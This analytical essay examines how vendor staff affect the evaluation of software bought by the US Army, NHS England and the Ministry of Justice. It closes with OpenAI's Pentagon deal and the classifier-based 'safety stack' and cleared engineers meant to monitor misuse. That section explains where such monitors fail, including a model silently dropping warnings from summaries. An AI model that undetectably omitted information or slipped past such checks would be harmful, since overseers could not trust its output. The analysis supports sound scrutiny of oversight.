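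Suspicion fell on the Army's intelligence directorate, G-2, which backed DCGS-A. Odierno asked Lieutenant General William Grisoli to investigate, and Grisoli cleared everyone. He found no "undue or improper influence" by G-2 on ATEC and no intent to deceive decision-makers about Palantir. But his 71-page report, which The Washington Times (2012) also obtained, includes emails that raise doubts about his finding. On 12 May, G-2's chief information officer, Lynn Schnurr, complained to a senior ATEC officer about the recommendation to supply Palantir servers. The next day, ATEC's executive officer wrote that he was rescinding the report and would send her the draft of the new one. Representative Duncan Hunter, a Palantir supporter on the House armed services committee, said the evidence in Grisoli's report did not support his conclusion.

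The Army had a reasonable argument for some of the changes. In written answers that TheBlaze published as *Questions submitted to the U.S. Army from 'For the Record'* (2014), it said the first version had to reflect Palantir's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and that the recommendations had to match the report's purpose. Interviews with satisfied users are a weak basis for a purchasing decision because they don't show how many bombs the same soldiers would have found with DCGS-A. The Army also signed a research agreement with Palantir on 30 May, so it was not wholly hostile to the company.

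Even so, an office that favoured one product complained about an evaluation of its rival. The evaluators changed the evaluation and offered that office the draft. IEEE's managerial independence, under which testers report without anyone's approval, is meant to prevent this kind of pressure. Whether or not the pressure was improper, it came from inside the Army and worked against the vendor.

Neither the newspaper's two accounts nor the Army's answers mention Palantir's own staff in Afghanistan, so there is no evidence here that the staff helped choose the soldiers ATEC interviewed or had any other contact with the survey. If they trained soldiers or built searches for them, the soldiers' praise may partly have been for that service. That praise would still have been useful to a buyer who knew how many Palantir employees came with the software.

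### Ten planted stories and six field representatives

DCGS-A underwent another operational test in May 2015 at Fort Bliss, Texas, with fusion tools now available on both sides of the security barrier. ATEC needed to know whether analysts could find important information and draw correct conclusions from it. It wrote ten storylines about an imaginary enemy, such as one in which insurgents set up a bomb factory, and fabricated matching intelligence, including intercepted messages and satellite pictures. It then hid this material in a database that held terabytes of other reports, many adapted from real wars. The soldiers knew that ATEC had planted some stories but not what they were.

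They did well, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016). The brigade found and destroyed the bomb factory so quickly that the enemy side set up a second, which the brigade also destroyed, and then a third, which the brigade had located by the time the test ended. Analysts completed the expected work on all five stories about insurgents but had more trouble with conventional warfare. In one story they tracked enemy troops and equipment accurately but attributed them to the wrong unit, which briefly confused them about the strength and position of the enemy's reserves. DOT&E judged the system effective, and suitable if users received intensive training, but still not survivable, this time because of weaknesses in the Army networks it connected to.

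The test also showed that the testers were badly equipped. ATEC delivered 6,090 files in 275 folders, and only 61 of the 113 planned measures had enough data for a quantitative evaluation. Fusion, the system's central purpose, was not among the 61. DOT&E had warned ATEC about its data two months before the test and had asked it to practise the whole process first. The testers could not extract the results from their own records, which was enough to weaken the evaluation whether or not anyone influenced them.

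This is also the one DCGS-A test for which DOT&E describes embedded technicians in detail. Six "field service representatives" worked with the test units: two at division level, two with the brigade and one with each of two battalions. DOT&E does not name their employer. The Army planned for trained soldiers to provide first-line maintenance in each unit, but during the test the representatives did most of it, and the soldiers mainly managed repair requests and advised users.

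This change affects some of the results. The technicians completed 73 of 86 repairs within an hour, or 85%, short of the required 90%, and the brigade's system was available 99% of the time. The unit had several specialists at hand, and soldiers working alone might have been slower, so both figures may overstate how well a unit following the Army's own plan would do. They could also understate it in places, because one representative switched off an air conditioner during maintenance and forgot to turn it back on, and a network switch overheated and failed.

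If the representatives worked for a contractor on the system, the combat-support exception in the law on weapons tests might not have covered all of their work, since they did more than the maintenance plan assigned them. Staff officers from both battalions told the testers that they wanted fewer embedded representatives and wanted soldiers to do the main maintenance. But there is no sign that the representatives chose the storylines or scored the answers, and DOT&E disclosed their role. A reader can therefore discount the repair times and still trust the finding that analysts located the bomb factories.

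### Palantir against Raytheon

After 2017 the Army began to replace DCGS-A in pieces called capability drops. The first was for battalions, and in 2018 the Army tried two candidates, from Palantir and the defence company Raytheon. In its *Distributed Common Ground System* entry for fiscal 2019, DOT&E credited the program office with involving testers early and effectively, so that the contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests supported one another.

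DOT&E praised the cooperation but disapproved the operational test plan for this trial. It was the only plan DOT&E listed as disapproved in fiscal 2018, when it approved 92. The first phase, in August 2018, was supposed to measure both products, but DOT&E found ATEC's data inadequate to characterise their performance. The program office then held an extra event in October to collect more data, and ATEC watched operational units use both products at Fort Bliss in October and November. Together these events gave DOT&E enough evidence to brief the Army on the faults of each product in March 2019, and DOT&E agreed that the evidence could support a choice between them. The Army chose one and began to field it.

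The trial is a fairly good example of IEEE's integrated arrangement. Vendors took part, the program office filled a gap in the data, and the office that judged the result remained free to reject the plan. Having a second bidder also helped, because it is harder for a vendor to explain away a fault that its competitor's product does not have.

The follow-up was weaker. The Army had agreed to show that it had corrected the winner's shortcomings, and invited DOT&E to watch soldiers use the product at Fort Bragg in June 2019. An unstable network prevented the demonstration. When DOT&E published its report, the Army had already begun fielding the product but was still looking for another suitable unit.

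### Capability Drop 2

The second replacement, Capability Drop 2, is a data platform meant to bring in intelligence from hundreds of sources, put it into a common form and give analysts tools to search and interpret it. The Army selected two vendors, ran developmental tests and a field test, and chose Palantir. After the award, the program office ran more tests but could not satisfactorily show that the platform could import, standardise and correlate the data.

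The office had expected a field test in June 2021 to provide the performance figures, using realistic data on a realistic network. According to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* entry for fiscal 2022, neither the platform nor the testers were ready. The Army had tried to build a "Test Harness", a set of tools to simulate intelligence reports and record what the platform did with them, but it did not work as designed. The Army therefore replaced the field test with an easier laboratory test that used a small sample of data. The program office, which was responsible for delivering the platform, ran the test.

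In March 2022 ATEC held what the Army had intended as the first phase of an operational test, and in September and October it held a larger event with units at several sites. DOT&E did not approve the plans as operational tests, so the Army ran the events as "customer tests", which ATEC performs for a program office. The plan for the larger event called for observers' notes, interviews, user surveys and images of users' screens. DOT&E objected that these could not show whether the platform's picture of the battlefield was accurate or complete.

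Suppose the sources send 1,000 reports of enemy vehicles, and the platform imports 700 and puts 35 of those in the wrong place. A screenshot of the map will show 700 markers, and the 35 wrong ones will look like the rest. Analysts may well rate the map highly in a survey, because nothing on it shows that 300 vehicles are missing. A tester needs a separate record of what each source sent to find out that the platform imported only 70% of the reports, and has to compare each marker with the original report to find out that 95% of the imported vehicles were placed correctly.

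According to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* entry for fiscal 2023, the plan had no method for checking whether data from each required source arrived accurately, or whether the platform's analysis matched the data it had imported. Neither check would show whether the sources were right about the enemy. Testers can establish that only in a scenario where they know the truth, as they did in 2015. In that test, analysts assigned real movements to the wrong enemy unit, an error that a screenshot of their map might not have revealed.

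The events of 2022 yielded some useful information. DOT&E thought the platform's advanced tools might work well if the underlying database was adequate. But the platform had limited success in importing data from the required sources, and DOT&E warned that analysts could not carry out intelligence missions without that data. Cyber tests of the cloud version followed approved plans and exposed vulnerabilities. The Army said it had dealt with them but did not verify the fixes. By the end of fiscal 2023 the Army had made Capability Drop 2 available to users, although only the cloud version's cyber defences had undergone operational testing. The Army had not formally fielded the platform, but that probably made little difference to analysts who were already using it.

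DOT&E does not describe what Palantir's engineers did during these tests, so the case is not evidence that the engineers influenced the tests. The testers' poor tools explain much of the failure. DOT&E had recommended since 2014 that the Army acquire automated tools for collecting and analysing test data, and nine years later the Army still had none. The program office's control of the 2021 test explains some of the rest. The vendor still benefited, because it had won the contract and DOT&E had no measurements to show how far its product fell short.

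DOT&E's refusal stopped the Army from presenting a customer test as an operational test and put the reasons on the public record, but it did not keep the platform from users.

### The "very high risk" memo

The Army's next large software project brought vendors and soldiers even closer together. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to connect commanders, soldiers, vehicles and sensors through shared data and AI applications. In July 2025 the Army gave a $100 million prototype contract to Anduril, a company that makes drones and battlefield software, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. General James Rainey described the work as "co-developing with our industry partners" in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. An Anduril manager said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second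 time* that the company would develop for three weeks, field the result with the 4th Infantry Division and use the soldiers' comments to plan the next round.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote an internal memo on the prototype's security. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Pomerleau first reported the memo in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, for the news site Breaking Defense.

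Any authorised user could open all the platform's applications and data, whatever that person's clearance or need. The platform kept no log of what users did, so a soldier could read or misuse secret information without leaving a trace. It also hosted other companies' applications that had not passed an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 that still needed review. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports Chiulli's conclusion that an enemy could gain lasting and undetectable access and that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk". *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) also quotes Chiulli on a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

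Anduril responded that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the program office and the vendor rank the vulnerabilities and reduce the risk. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it does not address the complaints about access, logging and other companies' applications.

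Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, was blunter and accused the leakers of bad faith. He said the company had fixed the problem by turning on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype lacked. If so, the fix was easy, but the features were off when Chiulli reviewed the system, so Luckey's explanation supports the memo's description of the prototype in early September. It may also show why someone other than the vendor had to look. An engineer who knows that a safeguard exists can easily think of it as part of the product, even when it is off in the version that soldiers are about to use, which is the version a reviewer has to judge.

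### Why an internal reviewer could be blunt

Chiulli's position in the Army probably helped. As chief technology officer, Chiulli worked under Garciga, outside the program office that had to deliver NGC2, and was the prototype's authorising official, the Pentagon's term for the person who must decide whether a system's security risk is acceptable. A written warning was therefore part of the job, and an official who approved the system without one might later have had to answer for a breach.

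The subject also made independent review easier. Whether a system keeps a log, or whether one soldier can open another's files, has a definite answer that a reviewer can find without the vendor's agreement. It is much harder to establish whether an AI application helps a commander understand a battle better, and the testers of Capability Drop 2 faced a question like this without the tools to answer it. Chiulli also wrote for colleagues, and outsiders learned of the findings only because somebody leaked them. DOT&E, by contrast, has a legal duty to report to Congress.

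This freedom to write plainly did not include the power to stop the project. Soldiers fired 26 live artillery missions with the prototype that month, and a second field exercise followed in October. It is unclear from the public accounts what conditions, if any, Chiulli placed on the prototype's use.

The Army's leaders were unhappy that the memo existed. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," said the under secretary, Mike Obadal, who wanted officials to raise such concerns in a discussion with the right people. When the vendor changes its software every three weeks, a discussion may get a fault fixed before a formal document has reached everyone who must read it. But a discussion leaves no record for a later evaluator to check. Without the memo, Anduril and the Army could still have said that they had fixed the early problems, but nobody outside would have known what those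 problems were.

Obadal's remark is also a warning about embedding, although he was not speaking about embedded engineers. In a project where soldiers, officials and vendors meet every day, it will usually be easiest to handle things informally, and a person who insists on writing things down can look like a bad colleague. There is no evidence that vendor staff tried to soften Chiulli's findings before the leak. The visible pressure came afterwards, from a company founder and a senior Army official.

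### From prototype to wider use in 2026

The Army says it has since built security checks into NGC2. Joe Welch, the official in charge of the effort, says every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Army Cyber Command has also assessed the platform's defences alongside its field tests. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it. As described, these measures address Chiulli's complaint about unreviewed applications, but the officials describing them have published no results that an outsider could compare with the memo.

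In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer over Lockheed Martin, which had built a parallel version with another division. *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline For NGC2 Modernization* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Palantir also contributed to the layer. Anduril said the decision followed ten months of work by its "industry-led team" on an operational evaluation with the 4th Infantry Division, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Anduril For NGC2’s Common Data Baseline*. By that description, a vendor led a team that worked on the evaluation of its own product, which is the situation Congress tried to prevent in the final tests of major weapons. The description does not establish who set the criteria or judged the results.

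The largest trial came in July, when about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert for ten days. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that troops there liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. They also said that equipment overheated and fairly often lost its connection, and that some applications did not show all the data they needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their new tablets, according to Axios.

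Working closely with the vendors had clear benefits. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords in moving vehicles while wearing combat gloves. Commanders complained, and the vendors redesigned it so that soldiers could log in once. A conventional test might have recorded the fault in a report months later. The desert exercise also tested the equipment against a live opposing force and in harsher temperatures than a vendor would have chosen for a demonstration.

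The exercise was less convincing as an evaluation. In *Army leaders* (2026), the U.S. Army announced on 29 July, the day the exercise ended, that NGC2 was "ready to scale", though the division's commander called it "functional but not optimized". The Army credited NGC2 with letting soldiers strike more targets in less time but gave no figures. It also promised to drop products that had failed in the desert, without naming any. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that the biggest risk to national security was moving too slowly.

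The rollout began within two months. In September, III Armored Corps in Texas started to receive the communications and computing layers in exchange for older equipment (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, with $162.8 million for a first period in which it will extend the data layer to I Corps, which covers the Pacific. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the desert exercise and the competition with Lockheed Martin as the background to the award. Neither that article nor the Army's July announcement mentions an operational test under a DOT&E-approved plan. One may exist, but the Army did not cite it when it decided to expand.

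## Palantir's engineers in England's NHS data platform

DOT&E evaluated Palantir's Army software from outside the program that bought it, but in England's National Health Service (NHS), the team that runs Palantir's data platform also measured its benefits. NHS England, the national body responsible for the platform, appointed an outside evaluator only in February 2026, almost two years after the rollout to hospitals began.

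The NHS Federated Data Platform works with a hospital's existing computer systems and shows their data in one place. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Powell, 2026), gives the example of a clinician who has to search several systems to find out what a patient needs for an operation and which theatres are free. Hospitals use different products on the platform for different jobs. One finds unused theatre time and helps staff book patients into it. Others flag waiting-list entries that may be duplicates or belong to people who have died. OPTICA tracks patients who are well enough to leave hospital but are still there, and Cancer 360 follows patients through diagnosis and treatment.

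By the end of May 2026, the platform was live in 139 trusts, the organisations that run England's hospitals, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026). Far fewer used any one product. In March, NHS England counted 25 trusts benefiting from OPTICA and two from Cancer 360.

### The contract and the suppliers' staff

A consortium led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023. Its other members are the consultancies Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar, and NECS, an NHS support organisation. NHS England's *Procurement* page values the deal at £330 million over seven years, but the firm commitment was for only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. The contract would have ended in March 2027 unless the government extended it, although people often call the decision due before then a "break clause".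 Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the commercial product underneath the platform. NHS England owns the data model it commissioned and the products its staff built, according to its *Contract explainer*.

The clearest account of what the suppliers' staff do emerged because of an error by NHS England. It had published a privacy assessment of the section of the platform where it collects data that can still identify patients, stating that only its own staff had access to those data. Dean (2026) reported in *Watchdog investigates contractor access to identifiable NHS patient data* that Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, a watchdog on health data, had received the same assurance. In fact, some suppliers' engineers also had access, and NHS England apologised.

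Three Palantir engineers have administrator access to that section, according to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*. They provide support around the clock and manage its settings, security and configuration. In June 2026 another 33 engineers from several suppliers had narrower access for particular projects. Their work included writing code and "assuring the development of new products". Suppliers' staff therefore take part in checking as well as building, although NHS England does not say whether any of them check their own company's code. An NHS England team inspects the logs of engineers' activity every month.

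These numbers cover one section of the national platform and leave out any suppliers' staff who work in hospitals. Each trust controls who can use its own copy of the platform, and the outsiders who help install a product may not belong to the consortium. For example, Imperial College Health Partners describes in *Real-world results with system-wide potential* how it helped two west London trusts introduce OPTICA.

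NHS England says its own staff develop and maintain many of the national products. Such staff could question a supplier's work, but there may not be enough of them. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs that NHS reforms had led skilled people to leave through voluntary redundancy. He also thought the NHS had become "overly reliant" on suppliers' skills because it had failed to develop its workforce (Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

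### Who chose the measures

In *NHS*, a written answer he gave as a health minister, Zubir Ahmed (2026) said the platform's own team had identified measures of usage and benefit for each product during its development. He did not say whether Palantir's engineers helped. Louise Schmidt, who leads the programme's work on benefits, wrote that an independent evaluation would improve how the programme could "define, measure, realise and publicise benefits". Because the programme was responsible for all four, it had a reason to prefer measures that made it look successful, even if no supplier's engineer suggested them.

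Some of the measures come from the products themselves. NHS England reported that by March 2026 hospitals had used the outpatient product to request the removal of 218,389 patients from waiting lists. The product adds to this count whenever someone suggests a removal. NHS England has no record of removals from before the product arrived, so there is no baseline. Hospitals can clean their lists with other software, so some of these removals would presumably have happened anyway. Hennessy also pointed out that removing "ghost patients" doesn't mean the real patients left on the list will be seen any sooner.

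The total depends heavily on one trust. Chelsea and Westminster had made 183,061 of the 217,846 requests (84%) by December 2025, according to figures NHS England (2026) released under freedom of information law. Two MPs misread that percentage at the committee's hearing in June. One took it for the fall in the trust's outpatient waiting list, and the other for the trust's share of the platform's benefits. The trust accounted for only 12% of the extra operations that NHS England reports.

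### Extra operations, step by step

The figure for extra operations is better sourced than the figure for removals, because it uses weekly reports that hospitals send to a national database. NHS England says hospitals with the theatre product had treated 111,589 additional patients by the end of March 2026. Its *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* describes the calculation. For each trust, analysts multiply the average weekly number of planned operations before the product arrived by the number of weeks reported since. They subtract the result from the number of operations the trust actually did, then add up the differences for all trusts.

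Suppose a hospital averaged 200 operations a week during the baseline period, before it adopted the product, and did 21,000 in the 100 weeks afterwards. At the old rate it would have done 20,000, so it adds 1,000 to the national total of extra operations. Now suppose it was already growing, from 190 operations a week at the start of the baseline period to 210 at the end. If growth stopped when the software arrived and the hospital stayed at 210, it would still add 1,000 over the 100 weeks, and another ten every week after that.

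New surgeons or a reopened theatre can also raise the number of operations. Recovery from the pandemic may have contributed too, since some hospitals used early versions of the products from 2022 and their baselines may include months when Covid had reduced planned surgery. The calculation has no comparison group of hospitals without the product, so it cannot separate the software's effect from these other causes. It can show that the hospitals together did more operations than their earlier averages predicted.

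The change was also uneven across trusts. By December 2025, 28 of the 41 trusts had done more operations than expected and 13 had done fewer. Newcastle, Northampton, and Chelsea and Westminster accounted for 44% of the net total. Foxglove (2026), a group that campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS, highlighted the 13 trusts and criticised the method for ignoring other causes. That criticism is right, but it also makes the negative figures poor evidence that the product failed. A trust that lost two surgeons could have a negative figure even if the software helped those who remained.

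NHS England nevertheless counted 39 trusts as "realising benefits" from the theatre product in March 2026. Its definition of this depends largely on whether staff actively use the product, so a trust can apparently count as benefiting even if it does fewer operations than before.

On 6 June 2026, NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect because it had not controlled for other variables. On the same page, NHS England still describes the figure as showing "how this product is helping trusts treat more patients". After complaints from journalists and the public, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the statistics watchdog, looked into the matter and published its findings in July as *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026).

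NHS England told the watchdog that it had never claimed its method could prove causation. It agreed to put the warning on the main benefits page, to publish trust-level figures regularly, and to make clear that hospitals had written the case studies on its website and that it had not verified them. The watchdog was satisfied that NHS England's chief statistician was independent, but wanted statisticians to have more influence over what ministers and press officers said. Some complaints alleged a culture of suppressing criticism of the platform, but the watchdog said it could not comment on the culture beyond NHS England's statistical work.

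### Delayed discharges, with a comparison group

One outside body has tested a published claim by comparing hospitals that used the product with hospitals that did not. NHS England says that after hospitals introduced OPTICA, average delay days fell by 13.58% among patients who had stayed more than seven days. A delay day is a day a patient spends in hospital after doctors have declared them fit to leave. Like the figure for operations, the 13.58% figure is a before-and-after comparison of the same hospitals.

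The Health Foundation, an independent charity, compared hospitals that used OPTICA with hospitals that did not. Its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, reported the results in a letter to the watchdog in July 2026. The two groups had very similar levels of delay and the same trend over time. Hospitals with OPTICA had been improving gradually before they adopted it and continued at about the same rate afterwards. NHS England also said on its website that delay days at the South Tyneside and Sunderland trust had fallen by 37% among patients who stayed more than 21 days. The Health Foundation found that the trust's performance had become markedly worse.

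According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's reply, *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking* (2026), NHS England objected that the two analyses covered different patients. The Health Foundation had included people who stayed less than seven days, while NHS England intended OPTICA for longer stays. The objection is fair, because a benefit for long-stay patients could be harder to see among all patients. But NHS England's own figure would have improved even without OPTICA in any hospital where delays were already falling. The Health Foundation calls its study a "descriptive analysis", so it doesn't prove that OPTICA has no effect either. Dixon added that staff may value the tool and that it may have other benefits.

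The study's history also shows how an agency can limit an evaluator it does not fund. NHS England had not commissioned the work, but it had supplied, in confidence, the list of hospitals using OPTICA. The Health Foundation therefore shared its findings with NHS England but did not publish them until freedom of information requests had made similar data public. Meanwhile the claim stayed on NHS England's website, and Dixon wrote that NHS England and Palantir continued to support it in the media. NHS England had calculated the favourable number that Palantir promoted, and there is no evidence that the company's engineers shaped the calculation.

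### The evaluation that ends in 2029

NHS England has now commissioned a fuller study from a team at Imperial College London. The team's method, set out in *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), is much better than a simple comparison of averages. For each trust, the team will estimate the trend before a product arrived and test whether the level or direction changed afterwards. The hospital that had grown from 190 to 210 operations a week would get no credit for that earlier growth. Where the data allow, the team will also compare trusts that have the product with similar trusts that don't, or departments that use it heavily with departments that rarely do. It will deliberately include places where the rollout went slowly, and settle its methods before analysing the outcomes.

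The evaluators control their methods but depend on NHS England for much else. NHS England pays them, grants access to data, agrees which products take priority, and reviews the project's risks with them every month. It will also manage the interview invitations. The evaluators set the criteria for choosing hospitals, which gives some protection, but critics may still speak less freely when invited by the body that runs the platform. Under the IEEE standard's definitions, the study has strong technical independence from Palantir but weaker managerial and financial independence from the office that wants the system. There is no sign that Palantir paid for this study or for the Health Foundation's. But the evaluators will use data stored on the platform and records of how staff used the products, so they will have to trust or test what the supplier's software recorded.

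Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director in charge of the platform, told MPs that the evaluator was Imperial College Health Partners. That organisation had helped to introduce OPTICA at Chelsea and Westminster, so it would have been judging its own work. The published strategy names Imperial College London, and Bhayat probably mixed up the two similar names.

Time is a bigger problem. The final report is due in April 2029. Martin Wrigley, an MP, told the hearing that NHS England's planning framework expects all acute, community and mental health providers to use the platform's core products by 2028–29. If they all do, few hospitals will be left as a comparison group for the later products. The team is starting with the theatre product and OPTICA, which many trusts still do not use.

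### Doubts in Parliament, and a date for Palantir to leave

At the hearing in June, MPs asked Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research organisation, whether she was unconvinced by the platform. "I don't think we know yet," she said. Hennessy said that hospitals that had relied on spreadsheets gained most, while places such as Greater Manchester already had tools at least as good. He agreed that the hospitals starting from scratch were also the most likely to become locked in to Palantir. Those hospitals are probably also the least able to judge its product.

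Ben Coleman, a committee member, asked whether officials had already made up their minds about extending the contract, since the evaluation would finish after that decision. Scobie suspected that appointing an evaluator had just taken longer than planned. Bhayat denied any assumption about the outcome and said a separate commercial review would inform the decision. Coleman also cited Financial Times reports about senior health officials with past links to Palantir or its partners. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill replied that, as she understood it, none of the people named had taken part in awarding the contract.

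After visiting two hospitals, Gill said she was happy with how hospitals used the platform. One was Chelsea and Westminster, which has reviewed and removed more waiting-list entries with the platform's products than any other trust. Staff there could show her what the software does, but she could learn little from them about how the average hospital uses it.

The British Medical Association has also objected, calling on doctors to limit their engagement with the platform, according to Foxglove's open letter *New Health Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026). The letter also reports that many trusts were slow to adopt the software because they did not find it useful. Much of the opposition concerns Palantir's military work and its executives' politics, and would probably continue even if a good study proved the platform's benefits. In July the health committee urged the government to find another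 supplier by the spring, according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*. A second select committee also opposed extending the contract.

NHS England and Palantir say that the platform is improving services and that the contract guards against lock-in. The government's body for major projects supports their case to some extent, having rated the programme "green" in July 2025, a rating that only 14% of such programmes received. But the rating means that the programme was on track, not that patients leave hospital sooner.

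In early November the Financial Times reported that a review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026), a post for Foxglove, objected that Palantir is obliged to support the service for up to 24 months after its contract ends. On 16 November the government announced that the contract would end in March 2029. The health minister James Frith said the extra time would let the NHS end its "over-dependence" on one supplier, according to *WIN* (2026), by the campaign group Good Law Project. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a replacement will start in late 2027. Imperial's final report will arrive a month after Palantir's contract ends, but earlier results on single products could still influence what the NHS buys next.

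Suppliers' engineers probably influenced this decision more than they influenced the benefit figures. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the committee that Palantir would have gained "a huge amount of insight" into how hospitals work and what they need from their data. When a supplier's staff hold more of that knowledge, replacing them takes longer, and a negative evaluation can change less in the short run.

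### The Ministry of Justice's own engineers

In November 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced three forward deployed engineers of its own, whom it described as the first in the UK government. They belong to its Justice AI Unit and work in prisons, probation offices and courts. *Announcing the first UK government Forward Deployed Engineers* (James and L'Huillier, 2025) describes engineers who watch a probation officer use 15 systems to write one report, then build prototypes and test them with staff. Their job is much like the one Palantir and OpenAI advertise, but they work for the department that will use the tools.

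This removes the conflict of interest that comes from the sale, because the engineers have no shares in a supplier and no contract to renew. If a better form would solve the problem, they can recommend one without costing their employer any revenue. The department also ends up with people who understand its systems and can question a vendor's claims, which addresses the lack of skill that Hennessy described in the NHS.

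The engineers still have a conflict of interest, because they help to choose the problem, write the tool and test the prototype. Their unit's reputation also depends on staff adopting its tools. The announcement, which the unit's director co-wrote, includes a promise that the engineers will build "things that actually work" but no mention of a separate evaluator. After three months with probation officers, an engineer may find it as hard as any vendor's employee would to report that the tool saves the officers no time. The department could ask analysts outside the unit to choose the measures and compare offices with and without the tool. This would be easiest to arrange now, while there are only three engineers and most offices have never seen them.

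NHS England's programme team chose to calculate the figures for extra operations and delayed discharges without a comparison group, so replacing every Palantir engineer with NHS staff would not fix that problem.

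## OpenAI's engineers as a safeguard in the Pentagon's classified systems

On 28 February 2026 OpenAI announced that the Pentagon would use its models on classified networks, with the company's own engineers working there as one of the safeguards. Vendor staff in the Army and the NHS were a possible source of bias in judging a product, but OpenAI presents its staff as protection against misuse by the customer.

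The deal came as talks between the Pentagon and OpenAI's rival Anthropic broke down. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final offer". President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets out three "red lines". The company's technology must not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

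Part of the protection is technical. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, the software around the model that enforces its limits. OpenAI uses classifiers in this stack to flag forbidden requests or answers, and can update them at any time.

The contract is less strict than the red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If those rules allowed a weapon to act alone, the clause would not forbid it. OpenAI answers that a cloud service could not power such a weapon, and that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today.

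On 2 March OpenAI published an addition to the contract that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the service. Because the addition bars only intentional surveillance, a search that collects Americans' data by accident would not obviously break the rule.

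OpenAI describes its staff's role more briefly. It says forward deployed engineers with security clearances will be "helping the government", and cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as people intend, will be "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the engineers would help "ensure" the models' safety.

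### Checking the customer and checking the product

OpenAI writes that its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, which means checking whether the Pentagon keeps to the agreed uses. The Pentagon also has to check whether the product works and is safe, and OpenAI can't do that independently because it built the product.

Suppose a military headquarters uses the model to summarise field reports. In one week, 40 reports warn of a roadside bomb, and the model leaves the warning out of four summaries. OpenAI's classifiers check for surveillance of Americans and for orders to weapons, and find neither, so OpenAI can truthfully report no violations. Somebody would have to compare the summaries with the original reports to find the omissions, and none of the safeguards OpenAI describes includes such a comparison.

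A serious argument for embedding engineers is that they can make the vendor's check on its customer much better. If a user asks for a list of every phone near a certain address, a classifier may lack the information to determine whether the address is in a war zone or in Ohio, or why the user wants the list. An engineer who works on the project probably knows both. Few people outside the government can see a classified system, so the vendor's cleared staff may be the only outsiders able to notice misuse.

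Even this check has weaknesses. OpenAI also expects the same kind of engineer to build relationships with the customer's leaders, according to its job posting, which is awkward for someone who may have to accuse those leaders of breaking the contract. Secrecy rules may prevent an engineer from telling managers without clearances what happened. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, the remedy OpenAI mentions is to end the contract, which would mean losing the customer.

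OpenAI's engineers may make no difference to independent evaluation of the product, or may weaken it somewhat if an understaffed office such as the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division accepts their explanations without checking them. Officials might also assume that safety researchers "in the loop" have already done the necessary testing, which OpenAI does not claim.

When OpenAI updates its safety stack, a new classifier that blocks more forbidden requests may also block some lawful ones. If the headquarters sends 1,000 lawful requests a day and a stricter classifier wrongly blocks 2% of them, the staff lose 20 answers a day. The update would strengthen OpenAI's check on the Pentagon but make the product less useful, and the Pentagon would need its own measurements to decide whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

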